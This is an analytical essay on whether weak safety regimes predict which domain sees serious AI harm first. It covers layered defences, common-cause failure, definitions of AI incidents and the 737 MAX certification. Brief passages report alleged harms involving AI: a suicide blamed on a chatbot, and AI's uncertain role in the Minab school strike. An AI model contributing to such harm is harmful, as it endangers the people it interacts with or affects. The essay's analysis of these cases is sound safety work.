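# Safety regimes and consumer AI use as predictors of where AI harm comes first

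## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems face very different safety rules depending on where people use them. A company that wants to put a new system into an aircraft, a medical device or the control room of a nuclear plant generally has to satisfy official rules and reviewers. A company with a consumer chatbot, a conversational AI product that the public can use without a professional in between, faces far fewer requirements. The same is true for many agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. This difference suggests that serious harm from AI will appear first where the defences are weakest, in chatbots and agents before aviation, medical devices or nuclear control.

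The forecast has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form predicts that the first serious AI harm will occur in the domain, meaning a field of use with its own rules, that has the weakest safety regime. Someone who holds this view could rank the domains by their rules alone, without knowing how many people use AI in each or how often the systems go wrong. In the weak form, the safety regime is one factor among several. This is hard to deny because it leaves open how much the regime matters compared with the other factors, and it is of little use to a forecaster until someone specifies that.

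"Serious AI harm" means death, grave injury or similarly serious damage to which an AI system contributed. Researchers need to set the exact threshold, and define what makes a harm "first", before they count cases.

### What a safety regime does

A safety regime is the set of rules, reviewers, reporting duties and enforcement powers that govern a technology in one domain. *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) divides such a regime into "director", "detector" and "effector" activities. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (1999), by the same group, describes these as setting standards, gathering information, and changing behaviour or enforcing the rules. A regime that lacks one of these does not work well, because regulators need information to check whether standards are met and enforcement to get a dangerous product off the market.

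Six questions make it possible to compare the safety regimes of different domains on one scale. They draw a good deal on nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has written down the general principles.

1. Must the maker show that the product is safe before release? Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), nobody may start operating a facility until the regulator accepts that the safety measures are adequate. The opposite arrangement is self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all.
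2. Is there an explicit failure target? A number, for instance a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour of use, gives a reviewer something to test against. The IAEA requires limits on risk but treats them as a legal ceiling, and expects operators to do better than the ceiling where they reasonably can.
3. Who reviews the product independently? A reviewer needs legal authority, technical competence and money, as well as freedom from pressure by the company under review.
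4. Must companies report failures? This covers near misses, events that could have caused harm and did not, as well as the harms themselves.
5. Who investigates? The body that investigates can be the regulator, a separate agency, the company, or nobody.
6. Who can stop use? A regulator may have the power to ground or recall a product, or may have to ask politely.

A mature safety regime has proof of safety before use, independent review, mandatory reporting, accident investigation and the power to stop use. An explicit failure target makes these much easier to check, though it is not part of the definition.

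Reporting and investigation are treated separately here, although one leads to the other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that learning from failures conflicts with punishing them. People volunteer less information to an agency that can fine them. Regulators may also prefer not to collect reports that make them look bad. An investigator with no power to punish tends to get more cooperation, but a regulator with that power can force a company to act, so a domain may well need both.

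Researchers disagree about how well a measure from older industries fits AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that would apply existing controls to advanced AI with minor changes. Other researchers have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that they identify hazards but need continuous monitoring after release to stay workable. Kierans and colleagues side with a group that would match each legal instrument to the kind of harm it handles best. This disagreement affects how to weigh the six answers. Wei and Heim point out that a language model can show unexpected new capabilities after release. If that happens often, proof before release is less useful for AI than for a valve, and reporting and the power to stop use are more useful.

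The six questions also assess rules, which are only a proxy for defences. The two can differ because a company can add filters and monitoring that no law requires, and a regulator can have powers it never uses. The strong form of the claim therefore depends on rules being a good proxy.

### Layered defences

The usual picture of how defences stop harm comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short paper for doctors, describes hazardous technologies as having many defensive layers. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people, such as pilots and surgeons, or on procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, and Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm comes when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through, so a hole in one slice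 does not normally hurt anybody.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions, such as too few staff, an alarm nobody trusts or a design defect, come from designers, managers and the writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Looking for latent conditions is more useful for prevention, because an inspector can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the particular slip that triggers an accident is hard to foresee.

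The picture grew out of nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987 when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison to cheese a few years later. Wreathall brought to the picture the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth. *Defense in depth*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the principle as the use of several independent and redundant layers, so that safety never rests on one layer alone.

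Two of Reason's early hypotheses, both listed by Larouzee and Le Coze, have conflicting implications for the forecast. One is that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable to latent faults than a complex, well-defended one, which is close to the claim itself. The other is that a more complex system can contain more latent faults. This counts against the claim because the strictest regimes tend to govern complex systems.

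### The arithmetic of independent layers

Reason's paper contains no arithmetic. Reliability engineers supply it. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, an analysis of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives the standard rule: if the safeguards fail independently of one another, the share of faults that gets through all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses. For three layers that each miss 10%:

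0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

So three safeguards that each catch 90% of faults together let through one fault in a thousand. Layering is attractive because nobody has to build a single safeguard that catches 99.9% of faults, which may be impossible.

The calculation depends on the two layers missing faults independently. Only the faults that the first layer missed reach the second, and these may well be the difficult ones. The second 0.1 in the calculation should be the share of these faults that the second layer misses, and independence is the assumption that this share is still 10%.

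Some readers take Reason's model to include that assumption. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the model on this ground, arguing that risk depends on how people have built and organised the system, not on chance. The criticism applies to the arithmetic but less to Reason, who wrote in his paper on the model that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. A latent condition such as understaffing can open holes in several slices at once and keep them open.

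### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, someone afraid of oversleeping plugs in several clock radios and sets them to different stations, but one power cut silences them all.

A common-cause failure needs two ingredients, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022): a cause, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to that cause. In the example the cause is the power cut and the coupling factor is the shared wiring. Sakharov gives a simple formula for two safeguards. If *c* is the probability that a common cause defeats both, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each fails for its own reasons when no common cause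 is at work, then

probability that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

The same reasoning extends to any number of layers. The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of faults and adds a common cause that occurs only 1% of the time. The last column shows the extreme case in which every layer misses the same faults.

| Number of layers | Independent | With a 1% common cause | Perfectly correlated |
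|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

With three layers, the small common cause makes the defences eleven times as likely to fail as the simple product suggests. Further layers hardly help, since going from three to ten lowers the chance of failure only from 1.10% to 1.00%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the two extremes of the bottom row, one in ten billion and one in ten, to argue that AI safety research should care about which techniques fail together. They examined seven safety techniques and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of those conditions.

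Software is especially prone to common-cause failure because every copy of a program contains the same defects from the first day, whereas two pumps wear out at different times. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lists identical designs, identical copies of software and unnoticed dependencies among the conditions that leave digital control systems open to such failures. The NRC also accepts that these defects can survive normal testing and that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely they are. So *c*, which has the largest effect on the results in the table, is usually unknown.

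Writing the same software twice improves reliability less than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure. In a further test across twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. A company that uses one AI model to check another should therefore not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss the same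 error.

The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure for grading a domain. A reviewer who relies on the maker's own tests shares the maker's blind spots, so counting that reviewer as a full extra safeguard overstates the protection. A strict regime can also fail badly if all its layers share one fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the "high-reliability" school have long disagreed about whether good organisation can prevent such failures in very complex systems.

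### What the claim leaves out

The expected number of serious harms in a domain over some period is a product of three terms:

expected harms = exposure × dangerous failures per unit of use × share not stopped by defences

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in users, hours, miles, flights or procedures. A dangerous failure is one that would lead to serious harm if nothing stopped it. The last term is the leakage from the table above. Sakharov's formula for a single accident sequence is similar. It multiplies the probability of harm without safeguards by the share that the safeguards miss, but it has no term for exposure.

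The claim concerns only the last term, but the other terms can matter more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strictly regulated domain has 100 million uses a year and one dangerous failure per 1,000 uses, and its defences let through 0.1% of those failures. The expected number of serious harms is 100 a year. Suppose a lax domain has 1 million uses a year and one dangerous failure per 100,000 uses, and its defences let through half. The expected number there is five. The strict domain has 20 times as many expected harms, even though its defences let through a far smaller share of failures (0.1% rather than 50%). If both domains started on the same day and these rates held steady, the lax domain would have about a 1 in 21 chance of having the first harm.

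The strong form holds, rather than only the weak one, if defences differ between domains by more than exposure and failure rates do, or if the domains with weaker defences also have more exposure and higher failure rates. Reason's model does not imply either condition.

There is also reason to expect the terms to work against each other. The IAEA wants the stringency of regulation to match the size of the risk, and where other regulators do the same, the most dangerous uses will have the best defences. A strict regime is then evidence of both a large hazard and protection against it.

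A safety regime can also prevent harm by reducing exposure. A regulator who refuses to approve a product, or orders it off the market, brings its use down to zero. The remaining safeguards are then untested, so the absence of harm doesn't show how well they would work once the regulator allows the product.

The hardest part is measurement. Observers can count harms and, with some effort, estimate exposure. Dividing harms by exposure gives harms per use, but that figure combines how often the system fails dangerously with how often the defences miss those failures. A low figure may mean that the defences are good or that the system rarely fails dangerously. Telling these apart requires a record of the dangerous failures that the defences caught, which may not exist where nobody has a duty to report near misses.

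## Deciding what counts as a first serious harm

Whether the first serious AI harm came from a medical device, a car or a chatbot depends on what counts as AI, how severe the harm must be, how much the AI must have contributed, and whether an allegation is enough. These questions have no standard answers. Wei and Heim noted that as of July 2025 experts had not agreed on what an AI "incident" is.

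A reasonable place to start is the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also keeps a monitor of AI incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, give its draft definitions:

- An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
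- A serious AI incident involves a graver version of the same harms: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident so large that a community or society stops functioning normally, and its own resources may not be enough to cope.

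These definitions are broad. Health includes mental health, and use includes misuse. An event with no deaths can be a serious incident if it violates rights badly enough. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a possible example, a Dutch tax authority system that wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud. The OECD also leaves each country to decide what is serious, so its definitions help organise the four choices but don't settle them.

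### What counts as AI

The broadest option is to count any automation as AI, and the narrowest is to count only language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most official definitions fall in between. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the European Union's AI Act, require that a system can infer how to produce its outputs. This includes machine learning and older expert systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, but not software that only carries out rules written by people. Hoffmann and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use a narrower definition in their classification of incidents, excluding all rule-based and statistical algorithms.

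Whether the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as AI harm depends on the definition of AI. A flight-control program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading passed a threshold, and 346 people died. *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), an entry in the OECD's monitor, classifies MCAS as AI because it made automated decisions from sensor data. That criterion is too broad, since a thermostat does the same, but an AI system wrote the explanation and the OECD does not present it as an official view. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, CSET's reviewers noted that it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or only sophisticated rules. If it was a threshold rule that engineers wrote by hand, it probably falls outside the Commission's definition, which would remove the deadliest aviation candidate from the count.

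At the narrow end of the range is *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, a June 2025 blog post by Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub. He counts only harms involving language models since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a footnote, he acknowledges that AI has been involved in many more deaths, in cars, factories and war. This limit is legitimate for a question about language models, but a reader who saw only the title would get a very different idea of AI's record.

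### How severe the harm must be

Words like "severe" and "catastrophic" need a number to be useful. On *CSETv0*, an early CSET scale in the AI Incident Database, harm is "severe" if a small number of people die or suffer grave injuries, or nearly do, and "critical" if many do. On a scale from the research group MIT FutureTech, harm is "catastrophic" above one million deaths. Forecasting sites use thresholds in between, such as 100 or 1,000 deaths.

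The threshold makes some domains more likely to come first, regardless of how well their defences work. An airliner carries a hundred or more people and a car carries a few, while a conversation with a chatbot usually involves one. If the test is a hundred deaths in a single event, aviation has a large head start over consumer chatbots, even if the chatbots are far more dangerous per hour of use.

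This changes if deaths in separate events can be added together. The OECD's definition allows this because it covers a series of events, and a number of small incidents can amount to a serious one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts harms into 13 categories and five levels of severity, but it rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many. The two approaches are easily mixed up. On the prediction site Manifold, the question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, but its creator later said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count if they reached 1,000 over the years. Under that ruling, a product with enough users can eventually reach almost any threshold, even if it is safer than what it replaced.

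### How much the AI must have contributed

Few accidents have a single cause, so requiring AI to be the only cause would exclude nearly all of them. The usual minimum is a "but-for" test, under which a harm counts only if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives this test to the editors of the database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The AI must have played an important role, but it need not be the main cause, and the test does not determine who was to blame.

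Hoffmann and Frase apply a similar test to two accidents. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash, so they do not count it. They do count the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, because the car's software was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late.

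The test is easier to apply to a machine's behavior than to a person's. Investigators can use a crashed plane's flight recorder to work out what the aircraft would have done without the faulty command, but nobody can observe what a person who died by suicide would have done without the chatbot. Two careful people can therefore agree on every fact of a suicide case and still disagree about whether it passes the test.

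Forecasting questions often ask for more than a but-for cause. The Manifold question on 1,000 deaths requires AI to be a primary cause. So does Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, which suggests reading this as legal or moral fault. Fault is different from but-for causation, because a court can hold a company or a driver responsible for an accident that would not have happened without the software.

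### Whether an allegation is enough

How much the AI contributed is separate from how well anyone has established it. A lawsuit can allege that a chatbot was the sole cause of a death, and an official report can prove that software played a small part in one. It helps to keep three terms apart:

- Alleged causation: somebody, such as a family, a plaintiff or a journalist, claims that AI helped cause the harm.
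- Contributory causation: there is good evidence that AI was one cause among several.
- Proven causation: a court, regulator or official investigator has found that AI was a cause, whether the main one or a lesser one.

The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, provided that at least one source supports the essential facts. Its editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. Under their guide, they write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when describing a pending lawsuit, and state a violation as fact only once a court or regulator has found it. If a company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing can therefore remain alleged permanently, however strong the evidence was.

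A "near harm" in the database is an event in which something outside the system prevented the injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't qualify. The OECD classes near misses as hazards instead of incidents. Neither a near harm nor a hazard can be a first serious harm, so anyone using the database's entries has to remove the near harms. Because the database usually leaves out successful automatic shutdowns, it also can't supply the missing record of dangerous failures that built-in defences caught.

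European law requires more than an allegation but less than proof. Under *Article 73* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) interprets the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" to mean that an incident must be a cause of the harm or likely to be one.

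The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how long a case can stay between these categories. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline overstates the finding, which was that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role was unresolved.

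The standard of proof also favours some domains. Officials routinely investigate airliner crashes, and Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause of the second 737 MAX crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a faulty sensor reading. No comparable body routinely examines a chatbot's role in a death. If only proven causation counts, a domain with a mature safety regime may come first because officials investigate its failures, while the causes of similar deaths elsewhere remain alleged. Accepting allegations removes this bias but admits claims that may be false.

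### How the "first" changes

The table applies six definitions to five candidates and is not a complete history. For example, a definition that counts any automation would include a case from 1979, before any event listed here, when an industrial robot killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan.

| Definition | First among the candidates | Date | Domain | Why it qualifies or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
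| Any automation, at least one death or grave injury | Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses | 1985–87 | Medical devices | Faulty control software contributed to massive overdoses. Fails if the system must learn or infer. |
| Machine learning, at least one death, AI as one cause among several | Tesla Autopilot crash in Florida, followed by the Uber collision in 2018 | 2016 | Cars | Autopilot did not brake for a crossing lorry and neither did the driver. Fails if AI must be the primary cause. |
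| Any automation, 100 or more deaths in one event | First 737 MAX crash | 29 October 2018 | Aviation | 189 people died, and 157 more in the second crash in March 2019. Fails if hand-written rules are not AI. |
| Language models, at least one death, allegation enough | Suicide of a Belgian man after conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app | 2023 | Consumer chatbots | His widow blamed the chatbot. Fails if causation must be proven. |
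| Machine learning, 100 or more deaths in one event, reported contribution enough | Minab school strike | 28 February 2026 | Warfare | A UN mission reported 157 deaths. Fails if a published official finding is necessary. |
| Language models, 100 or more deaths in one event, causation proven | None | – | – | Minab is the nearest candidate, but nobody has publicly established what a language model did there. |

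The last row is less remote than it looks. Anthropic's language model, Claude, is embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school.

Under two of the six definitions, the first serious harm occurred in a strictly regulated domain (medical devices and aviation). Under two others it involved a consumer product, and under one it occurred in warfare, which is neither. A person can therefore confirm the claim by counting only language models and accepting allegations, or refute it by counting any automation.

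A definition of AI broad enough to include all control software gives medicine and aviation decades more exposure than consumer chatbots. A definition limited to language models has the opposite bias, because these systems reached the public largely through chatbots. Under either definition, where harm came first is weak evidence about how well each domain's safety regime worked. Machine learning is probably the fairest of the three definitions, since several domains adopted it within a few years of one another, though a strict regime may still have kept it out of the most dangerous uses. Regimes also change, so the Therac-25 accidents should be compared with the device rules of the 1980s rather than today's.

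Which case counts as first can also change as older cases come to light. A family may discover a relative's chatbot conversations long after the death, and a lawsuit can reveal a harm from several years earlier. Editors of the AI Incident Database date an incident by when it happened, or by the date of a lawsuit or news report if they can't establish that. A forecaster who copies these dates without checking them could put two cases in the wrong order.

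If the threshold is as low as one death, the first harm can't be forecast because it has already happened, whichever type of AI one counts. A forecast needs either a start date, so that only later harms count, or a threshold that no event has yet crossed. It also needs a source that will decide the outcome. A workable question would be "After 1 January 2027, in which domain will a machine-learning system first contribute to at least 100 deaths in a single event, according to a published finding by a court, regulator or official investigator?" To be scored, the question would also need a closing date and a rule for what happens if no such event occurs.

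Without this much detail, two forecasters can watch the same event and both claim to have been right. Forecasters on Metaculus have given an 80% chance to the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Minab school strike passes the threshold for deaths. But *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. If the targeting software processed that record as designed, there may have been no malfunction, and the strike would not count.

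## Grading the defences in aviation and nuclear control

If the claim is right, aviation and civil nuclear power should be among the last places where AI does serious harm, because their safety regimes are about as strict as any. Those regimes were developed for machines whose designers could explain every part. Nobody can explain a trained neural network in that way, and regulators have so far kept such networks out of the most important functions, so a clean AI record in these domains is hard to interpret.

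### From hazard to certificate

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the European Union. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes the American process as having up to eight phases. The most important rule for software is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers nearly all the equipment on an airliner.

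Engineers start by listing the ways each aircraft function can fail (an altitude display can go blank, or it can show a wrong altitude without warning) and working out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. They then put each failure in one of five classes according to its effects. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how carefully the company has to develop any software involved. The last column below shows how Green Hills Software (2025), which sells operating systems for aircraft, matches the classes to software levels. The probabilities are those the industry customarily uses.

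| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or grave injuries, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
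| No effect | None on safety | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident limit among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and that a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each condition is therefore allowed a hundredth of the total.

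10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 is an assumption, and nobody can check the resulting rate by flying, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. This involves multiplying the failure probabilities of layers treated as independent, so the result has all the weaknesses of that method.

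Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this even to structural parts within a system. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules, the FAA acknowledged that it could previously have certified an aircraft in which an undetected fault plus one more failure would cause a catastrophe. Makers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations and list the necessary inspections, previously only industry practice, among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

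Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate like a pump's and needs separate treatment. DO-178C, the industry standard that both regulators accept, sets the amount of checking by level, with 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. At Level A, every requirement must trace to identifiable code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. People who did not produce the work do much of the checking. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or the pilot has pressed an override. For each of the three conditions, testers need a pair of cases in which changing only that condition changes the outcome. Level B requires only that tests produce both outcomes of each decision, and Level C requires only that they run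 every statement at least once.

Engineers measure coverage to find code that does something nobody asked for. If tests based on the requirements never reach a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. But the method can only show that the program matches its requirements, and the requirements may be wrong.

Other defences begin once the aircraft is in service. Operators must report accidents and serious incidents. Pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. This eases the conflict between learning and punishing that Wei and Heim describe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA, investigates accidents but cannot issue fines or ground aircraft. The FAA can order a fleet grounded.

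### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and the FAA certified it in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise more easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control program that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose back down.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were both high. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raising the limit at those speeds to about 2.5 degrees and dropping the g-force condition. This left the angle of attack as the main trigger. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

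A design like this was acceptable only because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within a few seconds. The ban on single failures covers catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply. But a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time.

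The FAA might have caught this, but US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, and it had delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

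On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the problem. In December the FAA estimated in its own risk analysis that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The US grounding lasted 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

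Most of the weaknesses in the defences came from one mistaken assumption about pilots. It made a second sensor seem unnecessary, allowed a shallower analysis, gave the FAA less reason to look closely and removed a reason to train the crews. These four defences were nominally separate, but they failed together, much as in a common-cause failure. The software checks could not have helped, because MCAS did what its requirements specified.

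The case counts against the strong form of the claim, because a domain with one of the strictest regimes let through a fault that killed hundreds of people. A defender of the claim could reply that the MAX did not really get strict treatment, since the reviewer had handed over the review. That is fair, but it also means that a forecaster cannot rank domains by reading their rules. After the crashes, the regime did better than most others would have. Official investigators established the cause, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Congress changed the law in 2020. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* now emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, as that law instructed.

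### Why learned components fit badly

MCAS followed a rule that people wrote. A component that learns its behaviour from data creates a different problem because, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the usual assurance methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, detail what goes wrong in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They start with requirements. An engineer can require a warning to sound below a certain height, but nobody can write line-by-line requirements for recognising a runway in fog, which is why a company would train a network to do it. The network's behaviour then comes from its training examples. Tracing also fails, because the network consists of numerical weights and no one can say which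 requirement a given weight serves.

Code coverage loses nearly all its value for neural networks. A test of an ordinary program enters some branches and skips others, so a tester can see what remains untested. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input and uses all its neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. A network with full coverage could still make serious errors, such as mistaking a motorway for a runway.

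Regulators want to replace these checks with "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on data it has not seen. This is reasonable, but the evidence is statistical and cannot meet the strictest grade. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about three billion hours of representative testing without a failure. The alternative is mathematical proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

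Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a way round this on simplified versions of ACAS X, a newer system for preventing mid-air collisions. ACAS X uses a table of situations and recommended manoeuvres that is too large for the memory of current aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. The team checked the network against every entry and stored the correct answers for the ones it got wrong in a small backup table, which takes over in those situations. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries correctly. The combined system gave the right answer for every entry, and for horizontal manoeuvres it was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

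This is probably the most convincing route to a learned component at the highest levels, but it is narrow. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the situations between them, and the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. The method also requires an existing, complete list of right answers, which isn't available for camera images or speech.

### Where the aviation rules for machine learning stand

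The FAA has no general rule for machine learning and decides case by case. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will be for learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a trial case in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because little can go wrong, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and the function is only Level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complied with the rules, and the network got no easier treatment for being part of a larger system.

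EASA is writing rules before it approves much. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first accept only applications with no machine learning at Levels A or B. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that also covers systems that learn by trial and error and "advanced automation" in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). This guidance is for discussion and does not allow such systems into service.

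A joint committee of the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is working on a standard that both regulators could accept. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first version to frozen models that have learned from labelled examples, and to Level C or below. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, a company cannot use the standard. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting papers expected in mid-2027.

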